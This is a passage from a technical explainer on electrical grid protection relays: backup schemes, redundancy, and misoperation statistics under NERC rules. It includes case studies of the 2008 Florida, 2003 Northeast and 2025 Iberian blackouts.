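A longer timer would be more secure, but the fault would also last longer. Altuve and colleagues simulated a network to find how long different faults could last before it became unstable:

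| Type of fault | Longest stable duration |
|---|---|
| All three phases | 380 ms |
| Two phases to ground | 600 ms |
| Between two phases | 820 ms |
| One phase to ground | Stable even after 5 s |

With the 150-millisecond budget, this network would have 230 milliseconds to spare in the worst case. Some relays use a longer timer for faults from one phase to ground, which gives a slow breaker more time and makes a false operation less likely.

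On some grids, even the fastest breaker-failure scheme is too slow to preserve stability. Whittaker and colleagues describe placing two breakers in series and tripping both at once. Either can interrupt the current, so the scheme does not have to wait to detect a breaker failure.

### When remote backup is enough

Remote backup needs no signal from the substation it backs up. In the example, relays at A, B and E respond to the fault current and trip breakers 1, 3 and 8 if that current lasts too long, so they can clear the fault even if all the protection at C has failed. Remote backup is also cheap, because the same relays already protect the lines between those substations and C.

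The main drawback of remote backup is delay. A remote relay has to wait longer than the slowest primary relay in the area it backs up. The time step between relays is at least 200 milliseconds. Altuve and colleagues put the usual operating time of remote backup above 300 milliseconds and the typical zone 3 delay at 800 milliseconds to a second. In their simulated network, a three-phase fault would have caused instability long before zone 3 operated.

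Infeed may also keep remote relays from detecting the fault at first. Some can respond only after others have tripped and reduced the infeed, so the lines open one after another and clearing takes even longer.

Remote backup is fast enough in some locations but not in others. In one of NERC's examples, a line's critical clearing time is 50 cycles and remote relays clear every fault on it within 40, so the line does not need a second primary system. In another, the critical clearing time is 20 cycles and remote backup takes 30 to 60, so the owner would have to change the protection so that no single component failure leaves the fault to the remote relays.

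Remote backup also disconnects much more of the network. All backup does this to some degree, and GE Vernova (2025) says that even a correct backup operation can count as a loss of security because it may isolate more of the system than necessary.

### What backup may share with the relays it backs up

In the GE Vernova textbook, Mason wrote that nothing that might make the primary protection fail should also make the backup fail. The cause could be the current or voltage supply to the relay, the battery that powers the trip coils, the relay itself, the trip circuit or the breaker. Mason concluded that backup relays fully meet this condition only if they neither use nor control anything in common with the primary relays. The practice was therefore to put them at a different substation wherever possible.

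By that standard, breakers 1, 3 and 8 are a better choice than 2 and T, which are in the same substation as the stuck breaker and more likely to have the same problem. Mason accepted that this would put more of the network out of service. Utilities with heavily loaded transmission grids now generally prefer local backup because it is faster and more selective, even though it is less independent.

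They can recover some independence by separating equipment within the substation. Electrical Engineering Portal's *The Philosophy Of Breaker Failure Protection* recommends giving two primary systems different relay designs, separate batteries and instrument transformers, separately routed wiring and, often, separate trip coils. Schneider Electric says that utilities rarely achieve complete separation. The usual compromises have different consequences:

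| Shared component | Reason for sharing | Consequence if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Breaker | Cost | Neither primary relay can clear the fault; breaker-failure protection takes over |
| Tripping battery | Cost; Mason called the risk minor | No relay that depends on it can trip a breaker, so remote backup may have to clear the fault |
| Voltage transformer | Cost and space | Distance relays lose their measurement; differential relays can still work |
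| Relay containing both primary and backup functions | Less hardware | Both functions can stop, for instance if the power supply fails |

Separate fuses for each relay reduce the risk from a shared battery or voltage transformer, but they do not help if the battery is dead. Le and Kidney report in *TPL-001-5.1 P5 Contingencies and Auditor Expectations* that NERC warned in March 2009 that single points of failure had caused three significant disturbances in five years. Mason's judgement about the battery may have been reasonable for one substation, but a large grid has thousands of substations where such a failure could occur.

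### Two relays, and when they fail together

Two relays that each fail to trip with probability x both fail with probability x², but only if their failures are independent. A shared cause makes the result much worse. Suppose each relay fails once in 100 faults, and a tenth of those failures come from something that disables both, such as a dead battery. Then:

probability that both fail ≈ 0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.0011

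The pair misses about 11 faults in 10,000 instead of one, and the shared cause accounts for nearly all of them. A third relay on the same battery would make almost no difference. A separate battery could bring the figure back close to one in 10,000.

A software mistake can also make primary and backup relays fail together. *Improvements in Feeder Protection* (Oens and Lange, 2006) describes a utility in Snohomish County, Washington, that bought its primary and backup relays from different manufacturers, partly hoping that if one algorithm missed a fault, the other would not. But the primary make had hardware and software problems, and one relay gave no alarm despite a burn mark on its circuit board. The utility began replacing that make and used two identical relays in later installations. No algorithm had missed a fault, but in those installations a software mistake could disable both relays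 at once.

Engineers name the ways of wiring relays together by how many must operate before the breaker trips: one-out-of-two, two-out-of-two or two-out-of-three. If x is the probability that one relay misses a fault and y the probability that it trips when it should not, and all errors are independent:

| Arrangement | Missed fault | Unneeded trip | Missed, if x = 1% | Unneeded, if y = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
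| One relay | x | y | 1% | 1% |
| One-out-of-two | x² | 2y − y² | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two-out-of-two | 2x − x² | y² | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two-out-of-three | 3x² − 2x³ | 3y² − 2y³ | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Busbars often have a two-out-of-two arrangement, in which both relays must agree to trip, because a false trip can black out a town when nothing is wrong, as in the seven-breaker network. If the relays miss a real busbar fault there, the town loses power anyway, and remote relays can still clear the fault, though more slowly. Requiring agreement is therefore reasonable if the grid can withstand the delay. If it can't, the utility may have to pay for a two-out-of-three arrangement.

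### The Florida disturbance of 2008

On 26 February 2008, one engineer switched off both the primary and the breaker-failure protection on live equipment in Miami, and a fault followed. FERC (2009) traces the problem to a switch at Flagami substation that connected a reactor, a device for controlling voltage. On two days that week, a dispatcher had tried to open the switch, and a lockout relay had tripped a breaker instead. The utility, Florida Power & Light, sent the engineer to test the switch.

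The engineer wanted to time the switch as it opened. According to FRCC (2008), the region's grid reliability coordinator, an arc formed across one phase of the switch, spread to neighbouring equipment and grew into a three-phase fault. No local relay could trip a breaker, so remote backup had to clear the fault. Relays at the far ends of nine lines tripped in zone 2. Those on three other lines did not, because the current kept changing as other lines opened, so relays further away had to act. Clearing the fault took 1.7 seconds, more than eleven times the 150 milliseconds in the budget above.

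Opening the lines around the substation cut off about 1,350 MW of customer demand. The long fault also lowered the voltage at the Turkey Point power station, where two nuclear reactors and other units tripped, removing about 2,500 MW of generation. Generators across southern Florida sped up during the fault and slowed after it. As the frequency fell, automatic relays disconnected about 2,300 MW more demand, which FRCC believes prevented a wider blackout. FERC (2010) puts the total losses at 22 transmission lines, 4,300 MW of generation and 3,650 MW of demand. All customers had power again within about three hours.

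FRCC found that the protection on the lines had worked as designed. The substation relied on local backup because remote settings become very complicated where many lines meet, but the engineer had removed that local backup. Two layers that could have failed separately were therefore out of service for the same reason.

A gauge on the switch had also failed to show a loss of insulating gas, and a correct reading would probably have stopped the test. The utility's maintenance practices prohibited removing the protection this way, but its procedures did not adequately require a supervisor or system operator to approve its removal. FRCC concluded that no practical monitoring system could completely cover trip circuits containing test switches, so utilities needed procedures to keep staff from disabling the protection on live equipment.

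## Who sets the limits, and how often relays act wrongly

In Miami, one engineer could switch off two layers of protection without anyone's approval. Setting a relay normally involves more people. An engineer at the company that owns the equipment chooses the settings, a colleague checks them, technicians test the relay on site, and neighbouring companies see any settings that affect them. North American rules require several of these steps. They also require owners to investigate each suspected misoperation, so there are good figures on how often relays act wrongly and why.

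### From a network model to a working relay

Suppose a utility replaces the relays on the north line in the seven-breaker network.

1. An engineer updates the computer model of the network. A wrong impedance here makes every later calculation wrong, so some utilities measure the line itself to check the figure.
2. The engineer uses the model to calculate the current at each relay for faults in different places, first with everything in service and then with particular lines or generators out.
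3. From these currents the engineer chooses the slope, reach and delays, and decides which breakers each relay will trip. The settings also have to leave room for heavy load, as American loadability rules require.
4. A second engineer checks the settings.
5. If another company owns the east busbar, the two companies compare settings and resolve any conflict.
6. Technicians load the settings into the relays and test them. If the relays at the two ends communicate, the technicians can use satellite clocks to simulate the same fault at both ends at the same instant.
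7. The engineer compares the settings left in the relays with the ones issued.
8. The utility reviews the settings periodically as the network changes.

Much of the advice on this work concerns ordinary mistakes. In *PCS Misoperations Report*, a presentation for WECC, the reliability body for western North America, Hanson (2025) recommends using standard templates for settings and having someone other than the installer check the wiring. Technicians sometimes load temporary settings for a test and forget to restore the real ones, so Hanson suggests an alarm that stays on while test settings are active. Hanson also recommends that new engineers have a mentor and start with simple overcurrent relays before moving on to differential and distance relays.

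### What the North American rules require

These rules were voluntary for decades. *Investigation of Misoperations on the North American BPS* (Sticht, 2021) describes how a faulty relay setting tripped a 230 kV line in November 1965 and started a blackout that affected about 30 million people. Utilities formed NERC three years later, but it had no power to enforce its guidelines. Congress provided for mandatory standards in 2005, after a larger blackout, and FERC approved the first 83 in 2007.

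The six-year and 15 percent reviews described earlier come from the coordination standard, PRC-027-1. It applies to companies that own transmission lines or generators, and to distribution companies that own protection for the main grid (Espino, 2023, *PRC-027-1 Compliance Internal Controls*).

NERC's standard requires each owner to have a process for developing settings and to follow it, but does not specify the settings themselves. The process must include updating the fault model, reviewing the new settings, and exchanging proposed settings with any other company whose equipment connects to the owner's. That company must reply, either identifying a problem or confirming that it found none, and the owner must deal with any problem before applying the settings.

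A second standard, PRC-004-6, covers what happens after a breaker opens. As Sticht describes it, the breaker's owner has 120 days to determine whether its protection misoperated and to notify any other company whose equipment may have been involved. That company then has 60 days from the notice, or 120 days from the event if that is later, to check its own relays. Once an owner finds the cause, it must write a plan to correct it and consider whether its other protection, including at other substations, has the same defect. Otherwise, it must formally declare why it will not take corrective action.

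### How often relays act wrongly

NERC counts a misoperation only when the protection of an element as a whole trips wrongly, late or not at all. The misoperation rate is the number of misoperations divided by the number of times protection operated. The counts in NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) give these rates for North America's main grid:

| Year | Operations | Misoperations | Rate |
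|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18,296 | 1,170 | 6.4% |
| 2021 | 17,454 | 1,172 | 6.7% |
| 2022 | 17,809 | 1,154 | 6.5% |
| 2023 | 17,871 | 1,118 | 6.3% |
| 2024 | 19,370 | 1,085 | 5.6% |

NERC found that the drop in the misoperation rate in 2024 was statistically significant, but the number of misoperations fell by only 3 percent from 2023, while operations rose by 8 percent. If operations had stayed at their 2023 level, the same number of misoperations would have given a rate of about 6.1 percent. A rate is useful because more operations usually mean more faults, and so more chances for a relay to err. But many misoperations happen when there is no fault, and those don't become more common in a stormy year.

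Regional figures show the same difficulty. The western rate reached a five-year low in 2024 even though misoperations rose from 196 to 213, because operations rose faster. In the Northeast, the rate rose from 8.3 to 12.3 percent, and about a third of that increase came from a drop in operations. The rest had several causes, including floods, a change in one company's reporting, and repeated misoperations of equipment that its owners had not yet fixed.

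More recent regional figures suggest little change. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* reports 53 misoperations in 1,223 operations in the last quarter of 2025, or 4.3 percent. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* gives a rate of nearly 6 percent for the Midwest in 2024 and projects a similar one for 2025.

The rate overstates the probability that a given relay will act wrongly when a fault occurs, because its denominator leaves out cases in which protection correctly held. If a fault occurs on the north line, that line's own protection should trip, while the protection of the south line and both busbars should hold. When all four act correctly, the denominator includes only the trip.

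In another respect, the 5.6 percent figure understates relay failures, because it leaves out those that a redundant relay covers. If one of the north line's two relays fails and the other trips on time, NERC counts no misoperation because the line's protection worked as a whole.

### Which errors are most common

Sticht found in NERC's data that a substantial majority of misoperations are unneeded trips, as one would expect given that designers have long preferred unneeded trips to missed faults. Roughly half of these trips happen during a fault elsewhere, and the rest happen with no fault at all.

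The rarer errors can do more harm. NERC now gives each misoperation an impact score of up to 1, based on the voltage, the type of equipment, the cause and the kind of error. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025), which covers a region that includes Ohio and Pennsylvania, describes one that scored 0.94. Staff had left an error behind after working on the protection, so a relay failed to trip a generator during a fault at 345 kV, which could have damaged the generator. The highest score in the West over five years was 0.87, for a slow trip during a fault. These scores reflect the weights NERC chose and do not measure actual damage.

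WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) gives the most detailed breakdown of causes:

| Cause | Misoperations in the West, 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong settings | 88 | 41% |
| Errors left behind after work on site | 17 | 8% |
| Design errors | 10 | 5% |
| Logic errors | 6 | 3% |
| Relay failures | 30 | 14% |
| Current and voltage transformers and their wiring | 17 | 8% |
| Communication failures | 16 | 7% |
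| Batteries and trip circuits | 7 | 3% |
| Unknown | 12 | 6% |
| Other | 11 | 5% |

WECC classifies the first four causes as human error, which accounts for 57 percent of the total. The share was lower across North America in 2024, at 43 percent, with wrong settings alone accounting for 26 percent. In ReliabilityFirst's region, human error caused 39 percent of misoperations between 2020 and 2024, and equipment and communication failures caused 44 percent.

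Misoperations caused by wrong settings in the western grid rose by 60 percent in one year, from 55 to 88. WECC suggests that engineers may be unfamiliar with the new microprocessor relays they are installing, and that utilities have lost experienced staff. Every western misoperation in 2024 that came from wrong settings, logic or design involved a microprocessor relay. These relays have more functions, which gives engineers more settings to get wrong. But they are also widespread and receive nearly all new settings, so the 2024 record doesn't show that older relays are safer.

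### Defects that wait for a fault

In the 1990s, the engineers Arun Phadke and James Thorp and their colleagues developed the idea of hidden failures to explain how one fault could lead to the loss of several healthy lines. These failures go unnoticed until abnormal conditions expose them.

A small mistake on the north line shows how this happens. Before technicians disconnect a relay from a current transformer, they join the transformer's terminals with a shorting screw, because an open circuit there can produce a dangerous voltage. Hanson lists leaving these screws in place as one of two common errors in these connections. Suppose a technician forgets to remove one at breaker 3.

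1. The relay now measures no current at breaker 3. The line is carrying 1,000 A, so the relay calculates an operating current of 1,000 A when the true figure is zero.
2. The engineer has set a minimum operating current of 1,200 A, so that the loss of one signal will not trip the line under normal load. The relay does not trip, and the line works normally for months.
3. A fault occurs on the south line near breaker 5. About 5,000 A flows along the north line towards it and out through breaker 3.
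4. The relay measures 5,000 A in and nothing out. The difference of 5,000 A is above both the 1,200 A minimum and the 625 A that a 25 percent slope requires, so the relay trips.
5. The south line's relays correctly trip too. Both lines are out of service, and the town loses power.

The minimum current worked as intended in step 2, but it also hid the defect. A second relay would not have helped if either relay could trip the line. The simplest way to find the screw is to read the relay's operating current once the line is carrying load, as Hanson recommends. That current should be close to zero, but here it would be 1,000 A.

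Blocking schemes are vulnerable in a similar way. ReliabilityFirst mentions cases in which staff failed to remove a carrier ground, a connection that earths the signalling equipment while people work on it. The relay at that end then cannot send a blocking signal, and nobody may notice until a fault just beyond the line makes the far relay trip wrongly. MRO, the reliability body for the Midwest, reports that blocking schemes and overcurrent relays often misoperate after faults outside the zone, and that these misoperations are more likely to cause several outages than those that occur without a fault.

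Misoperations are also common in larger disturbances. NERC found them in 34 of the 60 transmission events that met its reporting criteria in 2024, or 57 percent, and in 46 of 70 the year before. Some of these events may have started for other reasons and met the criteria only because a misoperation made them worse, which MRO says can happen with breaker-failure and busbar protection.

### How engineers judge a trip afterwards

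These figures are possible because engineers can usually tell what a relay should have done. They defined its zone before the fault, so once they know where the fault was, they know which breakers should have opened. Microprocessor relays and separate fault recorders store the signals the relays sent and the currents and voltages around the time of the trip.

In the example with the shorting screw, breakers 2, 3, 4 and 5 opened. A repair crew finds the damage on the south line, so only 4 and 5 should have opened. The north line's recording shows 5,000 A entering at breaker 2 and none leaving at breaker 3. But the recording from breaker 5 shows nearly the same 5,000 A coming from the east busbar. The south line is the only other path from the grid to that busbar, so the current must have passed through breaker 3, and the measurement there was wrong. A technician then knows to inspect the measuring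 circuit at breaker 3, and the utility can check other relays installed by the crew that installed this one.

Owners report their own misoperations, and committees of protection engineers in the West and in ReliabilityFirst's region review the reports every quarter and question unclear ones. ReliabilityFirst says owners often choose not to make the corrections its committee suggests, or forget to update a report once they find the cause. A NERC working group plans to publish its first annual analysis of misoperations for protection engineers by the end of 2026 (NERC, 2026).

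Investigators do not always find the cause of a misoperation. Unexplained misoperations in the West fell from 18 in 2020 to 12 in 2024, which WECC takes as a sign of better diagnosis. NERC's *Misoperations Impact Score* gives an unknown cause twice the weight of an equipment failure, because an undiscovered defect can cause the same error again. Owners sometimes add to this risk by returning equipment to service before examining it properly. ReliabilityFirst attributes this to pressure to restore power, and recommends that owners arrange the outages they need to find the fault in the protection.

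## How relay trips spread the blackouts of 2003 and 2025

A trip normally stops the fault current, which lets neighbouring relays reset. In two large blackouts, trips instead led more relays to trip, many of them with no fault on the equipment they protected. In Ohio in August 2003, each line that a relay disconnected put more load on the remaining lines. In Spain in April 2025, each power plant that disconnected raised the voltage at the others.

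### Sammis-Star and the lines that followed

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power, some for four days. According to the official account, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the trouble began around Cleveland, in the utility FirstEnergy's network. From 15:05, several of its lines touched trees, and relays correctly disconnected the lines. Their load moved to the lines still in service, and the voltage fell.

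At 16:05:57, a distance relay disconnected Sammis-Star, a 345 kV line that brought power from south-eastern Ohio to the north, although the line had no fault. Its current was above the emergency rating and its voltage was low, so the apparent impedance fell inside zone 3, an example of the load encroachment described earlier. The line was also carrying almost ten times as much reactive power as earlier in the day. Reactive power is energy that flows back and forth between the grid and the magnetic and electric fields of its equipment, and a heavy flow of it can make the current lag further behind the voltage, as fault current does. The investigators concluded that the relay "operated as it was designed to do".

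In less than five minutes, thirteen more important lines tripped on zone 3 or on settings that worked like it. The main ones were:

| Time | Line | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 16:08:59 | Galion–Ohio Central–Muskingum | Weakened the supply to northern Ohio from the south |
| 16:09:06 | East Lima–Fostoria Central | Cut the main path from the south and west; the flow from Michigan into northern Ohio jumped from 200 to 2,300 MW |
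| 16:10:36 | Argenta–Battle Creek, Argenta–Tompkins and Battle Creek–Oneida | Cut paths across Michigan towards Detroit |
| 16:10:38.6 | Perry–Ashtabula | Separated northern Ohio from Pennsylvania; a surge of 3,700 MW entered Michigan from Ontario |

The Galion line first tripped on a fault to ground, and a zone 3 relay tripped it again after it reclosed. In Michigan, owners had set some zone 2 relays to overreach their lines by more than 200 percent, without the delay that remote backup needs.

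All these relays acted according to their settings. The Task Force called them the common mode of failure that accelerated the spread of the blackout. Several companies had set their backup relays in the same way, so the relays tripped wrongly under the same conditions, although none of the equipment was broken.

### What a slower cascade might have allowed

The investigators were certain that the zone 2 and zone 3 trips had greatly expanded and sped up the blackout, though they did not think the trips had caused it. Without these trips, an overloaded line might have stayed in service for 20 or 30 minutes, until its conductors heated up and sagged into something, causing a real fault. One Ohio line, Dale–West Canton, lasted 20 minutes at 160 to 180 percent of its normal rating. The grid stayed stable until at least 16:10:38, so it could probably have readjusted after each line loss.

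The investigators thought that if this stage had lasted between 15 minutes and an hour, someone might have recognised the problem and disconnected enough customers to relieve the lines, or an automatic scheme might have done so.

More time might not have helped the operators. FirstEnergy's control-room computers had been failing since 14:14, and its operators had not disconnected customers in the hour after the first line tripped. An automatic scheme would have needed less time. North-eastern Ohio had none that disconnected customers when voltage fell, but the investigators' modelling suggests that one might have operated by 16:09:06 and reduced or removed the overloads that followed.

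The cascade was over about seven minutes after Sammis-Star tripped. By then more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. The cascade stopped spreading partly because the swings in voltage and current weakened with distance until they were too small to trip relays. Networks with many high-voltage lines, such as PJM's 500 kV grid, also absorbed the swings better than the sparser networks of western Ohio and Michigan.

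Relays also helped to contain the blackout. Their trips separated the north-east from the rest of the eastern grid, so power could no longer surge into it, and then broke the separated area into islands. An island kept running if it had enough generation for its customers or if automatic load shedding cut demand to match. Most of New England and Canada's Maritime provinces kept power this way. Cleveland lost power because load shedding there disconnected about 1,750 MW, which was too little.

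### Keeping relays from tripping on load

The main remedy for the relays was NERC standard PRC-023, whose first version FERC approved in 2010. It governs loadability, which is how much load a line can carry before its relays trip as if there were a fault. Owners typically must set a line's relays not to trip at or below 150 percent of the line's highest seasonal rating. The test assumes the voltage has fallen to 85 percent of normal and the current lags the voltage by 30 degrees. In some cases, owners can choose other criteria, such as 115 percent of a 15-minute rating. The current version, PRC-023-6, keeps the 150 percent test.

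One objection is that the standard weakens remote backup. For example, suppose the 345 kV line used earlier to explain distance relays is rated at 1,500 A. Its relays must then not trip at or below 2,250 A.

- The original zone 3 setting of 78.4 Ω passes easily.
- The 136 Ω setting, which allows for infeed that triples the current in the next line, fails because it would trip at about 1,940 A.
- The longest setting that passes is about 117 Ω. With the same infeed, it covers only about 80 percent of the next line.

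This relay would then provide no backup for a fault in the last fifth of that line until other sources disconnected. The utility would depend on the backup inside the next substation. An engineer had switched off that kind of backup in Miami in 2008, and remote relays still cleared the fault there, though they took 1.7 seconds.

The objection is strongest for old relays with a plain circular trip region. On a newer relay, an engineer can use the methods described earlier to exclude load and still keep the full reach along the line. Many utilities had decided before the standard existed that long-reaching backup was not worth the risk. The Task Force noted that many regions of the United States and Canada had already eliminated zone 3 relays on lines of 230 kV and above.

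A second limitation is that the test covers only one moderately bad condition, and worse ones occurred in 2003. The voltage on the East Lima line was about 80 percent when it tripped. At 80 percent voltage, with the current lagging by 45 degrees, a relay with the same circular region that just passes the test would trip at about 111 percent of the line's rating.

The standard also concerns steady load. According to the investigators' simulations, the lines into Michigan from the west and north were not overloaded before they tripped, and by then power was swinging across the region. A limit on tripping for load might have kept Sammis-Star in service and prevented those swings, but it would not necessarily have kept the Michigan lines in service once the swings began.

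### Why the voltage rose in Spain

On 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power, leaving more than 50 million people without electricity. ENTSO-E set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators, which published its final report on 20 March 2026. ENTSO-E's summary, *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), describes the event as the first blackout in Europe to involve a cascade of power plants disconnecting as the voltage rose.

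Operators control voltage mainly through reactive power. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. A transmission line does both, because its capacitance produces a fairly constant amount while its inductance absorbs an amount proportional to the square of the current. If the current falls by 10 percent, the absorption falls by 19 percent. A lightly loaded line can therefore produce more reactive power than it absorbs, which raises the voltage. Reactive power is also hard to transmit over long distances, so operators need equipment near the problem to absorb it.

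Spain had three main ways to absorb it that morning, and each had a weakness:

- Conventional power stations can adjust their absorption continuously. Only ten were providing this service, with few in the south-west, where most of the solar plants were. Several did not absorb as much as the operator's instructions required.
- Shunt reactors are large coils that absorb reactive power when connected. Spanish operators switched them by hand.
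- Wind and solar plants operated at a fixed power factor, which means that their reactive power was a set proportion of their output, whatever the voltage.

Events in the half hour before the blackout left the grid with less room for a rise in voltage. Power began to oscillate across Iberia at 12:03, and between Iberia and eastern Europe at 12:19. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, and its French counterpart damped both oscillations by reconnecting lines and cutting exports to France. These steps spread less power over more lines, which raised the voltage. Red Eléctrica had also disconnected some reactors when the voltage dipped during the oscillations. Only about 58 percent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, according to ENTSO-E's briefing slides, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026).

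Even so, the oscillations had died away, and the voltage on the 400 kV grid was below 420 kV, within the 435 kV limit under Spanish rules.

### Ninety seconds of disconnections

From 12:32:00, large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 MW in 48 seconds without tripping. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed account of the final report, links such ramps to schedule changes and market signals. The amount of reactive power the plants absorbed followed their output, so it fell too. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, estimate the drop at about 100 Mvar (the unit for large amounts of reactive power), assuming a power factor of 0.98.

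Smaller plants were dropping out too, and the net demand of local distribution networks rose by about 317 MW. This was partly because rooftop solar panels disconnected and partly because some appliances draw more power at higher voltage. Then the larger trips began:

| Time | Generation disconnected | Voltage on the 400 kV grid | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | 208 MW of small wind and solar plants | Within the limit | Unknown |
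| 12:32:57 | 355 MW near Granada | 417.9 kV, within the limit | Overvoltage relay on a transformer |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW near Badajoz | Within the limit | Overvoltage relays |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | 928 MW in five provinces | Within the limit | Overvoltage relays in some cases; mostly unknown |
| After 12:33:18 | Cascade across Spain, then Portugal | Rose above 435 kV | Mainly overvoltage |

Spain and Portugal began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe at 12:33:19. The link to Morocco tripped a second later because of low frequency. At 12:33:21, relays that detect a loss of synchronism opened the alternating-current lines to France and kept the disturbance from spreading further into Europe. The direct-current link to France kept exporting power until 12:33:24 because operators had set it to a constant flow while damping the oscillations.

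### Which trips were premature

An overvoltage relay protects equipment from insulation damage by disconnecting it when the voltage stays too high. Spanish plants had to stay connected up to either 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they were built. Judged by the grid's voltage, the three largest groups of trips were premature, because they disconnected about 2,000 MW before that voltage reached either limit.

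Some of the relays that tripped may have been set correctly, because many did not measure the voltage of the 400 kV grid. The clearest example is the trip near Granada, where a transformer connected several wind and solar plants to the 400 kV grid. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* places the overvoltage relay on the transformer's 220 kV side. If the transformer had a ratio of exactly 400 to 220, 417.9 kV on the grid side would correspond to about 230 kV on the plants' side, which is below the 245 kV upper limit on Spain's own 220 kV grid. But a transformer's tap changer alters the ratio, and the plants' network can raise the voltage further. The voltage at the relay may therefore have been too high for the equipment, even though the 400 kV grid was 17 kV below its limit.

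That relay disconnected plants that the grid needed while the grid's voltage was within the permitted range. The grid-side voltage is not enough to determine whether the relay's setting broke a rule.

Other trips were clearly wrong. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that at least ten did not comply with the applicable requirements, while Red Eléctrica (2026) counts at least nine incorrect disconnections. Some relays were set to trip below the required voltage. Others tripped without a delay to let a brief peak pass, or measured the voltage away from the plant's connection to the grid.

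Operators run a grid so that it can survive the loss of any one element. In its defence, Red Eléctrica argues that the nine wrong disconnections it counted were far more than this rule prepares a grid for. The comparison is fair up to a point, but each disconnection made the next more likely, so the nine were not independent.

Bialek notes that the panel could not establish the cause of most of the trips at 12:33:17, the largest of the three groups. Poor records are part of the reason. Modern Power Systems reports that the panel had significant difficulty getting good data from several Spanish distribution and generating companies. Engineers often could not tell why a plant had disconnected or whether it should have, as they usually can after an ordinary fault.

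After 12:33:18, the grid was above 435 kV, so the rules no longer required every plant to stay connected. Some of the later trips were probably correct, but they still made the situation worse.

### How each trip raised the voltage for the rest

The plants near Granada were absorbing 165 Mvar when they disconnected. That was more than the grid had lost from the 500 MW ramp, and it disappeared in an instant. Two effects followed:

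1. The reactive power that the plants had been absorbing stayed on the grid, so the voltage nearby rose.
2. The plants' 355 MW no longer flowed along the lines out of the region. The lines carried less current and absorbed less reactive power themselves, so the voltage rose further.

The higher voltage brought other plants closer to their thresholds. When those plants disconnected, the same two effects pushed the voltage up again. Rooftop panels also raised the voltage when they tripped, because towns then drew more power from the transmission grid, which left less to flow over some of the long lines.

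Nineteen seconds passed between the trip near Granada and the next large one, too little time for an operator to choose and connect a reactor. The panel concluded that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds, according to Albustami and Taha. Only equipment that responds automatically to voltage could have limited the rise, and the panel's simulations suggest that such equipment would have been enough. Power Magazine reports that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, and Red Eléctrica cites simulations in which the blackout does not happen if conventional power stations absorb more reactive power.

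### Why load shedding could not stop it

Both countries had automatic schemes that disconnect customers when the frequency falls, which normally means there is too little generation. The schemes operated as designed between 12:33:19 and 12:33:22. By then the two countries were already falling out of step with the rest of Europe, and plants were still disconnecting because of high voltage.

Disconnecting customers could help restore the balance between generation and demand, but it made the overvoltage worse, as the plant trips had. Many customers' machines absorb reactive power, and without their demand the lines carried even less current. Bialek reports the investigation's finding that blocking the disconnection schemes would not have prevented the blackout.

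More inertia would not have prevented the blackout either. Inertia is the tendency of heavy rotating generators to resist changes in speed. Wind and solar plants provide little of it, and some commentators blamed the blackout on this lack. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's finding that Spain and Portugal would have lost synchronism even with much higher inertia.

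### Many causes, and a dispute over blame

The panel attributed the blackout to a combination of factors, including the oscillations, weak voltage control, rapid reductions in output, and generator disconnections. It said its report was not meant to assign liability.

The parties have drawn different conclusions from the report. Red Eléctrica announced that the report had cleared it and emphasised the generating companies' faults, a reading that clearly serves its interests. In April 2026, Spain's competition and markets regulator opened investigations into Red Eléctrica for alleged "very serious" breaches of electricity law and into the large generating companies for alleged "serious" ones. Bialek had seen no results by August.

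Bialek puts more weight on institutions. In his view, Spain concentrated on building wind and solar plants and paid less attention to changing how it operated the grid. The plants could have helped control the voltage, but Spanish rules did not require them to. UKERC adds that Red Eléctrica had identified this gap before the blackout and was waiting for the regulator to approve new requirements.

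Portugal's experience offers some support for this explanation. Its wind and solar plants above 1 MW do contribute to voltage control, and none of its generators disconnected until the voltage in southern Spain rose sharply at 12:33:18. Portugal also had a lower voltage limit, 420 kV, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of voltage control. But both differences suggest that the problem was how the grid was run, rather than wind and solar power as such.

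### When every relay follows its own rule

Engineers coordinate relays by deciding which one should act first for a fault in a given place. But the problem in Ohio in 2003 was an overload, and in Spain in 2025 it was high voltage across a large area. Neither had a single faulty element that a breaker could isolate. When a relay tripped, it protected its own equipment but shifted the problem to neighbouring equipment.

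The relays in 2003 operated according to their settings, so enforcing those settings would not have helped. The defect was in the settings themselves, which each owner had chosen to detect distant faults but which also allowed a relay to trip under heavy load. PRC-023 therefore changed how relays must be set.

In Spain, some relays also disconnected plants earlier than the rules allowed. This mattered because those plants stopped absorbing reactive power while there was still time to bring the voltage down. But even with correct settings, the margin would have been narrow, because the rules let the grid operate at up to 435 kV and let some plants disconnect at that same voltage. Disconnecting a plant also removes the same amount of absorption whether it happens correctly at 440 kV or wrongly at 418 kV.

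The panel therefore recommended that owners and grid operators check overvoltage settings and investigate unexpected trips on ordinary days, before a larger disturbance exposes the same defect. It also recommended that Spain keep its 400 kV grid at or below 420 kV, which would leave a margin of 15 to 20 kV below the voltage at which plants may disconnect. Wind and solar plants should respond to voltage, and reactors should switch automatically. The recommendations are voluntary, but in October 2025 Spain began authorising renewable plants to control voltage.

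Setting relays to wait longer has its own risks. Overvoltage can destroy insulation, and an overloaded line eventually sags into whatever is beneath it. The trips in 2003 came too soon for the grid, but a line that never trips on overload may develop a real fault, as the first lines in Ohio did.

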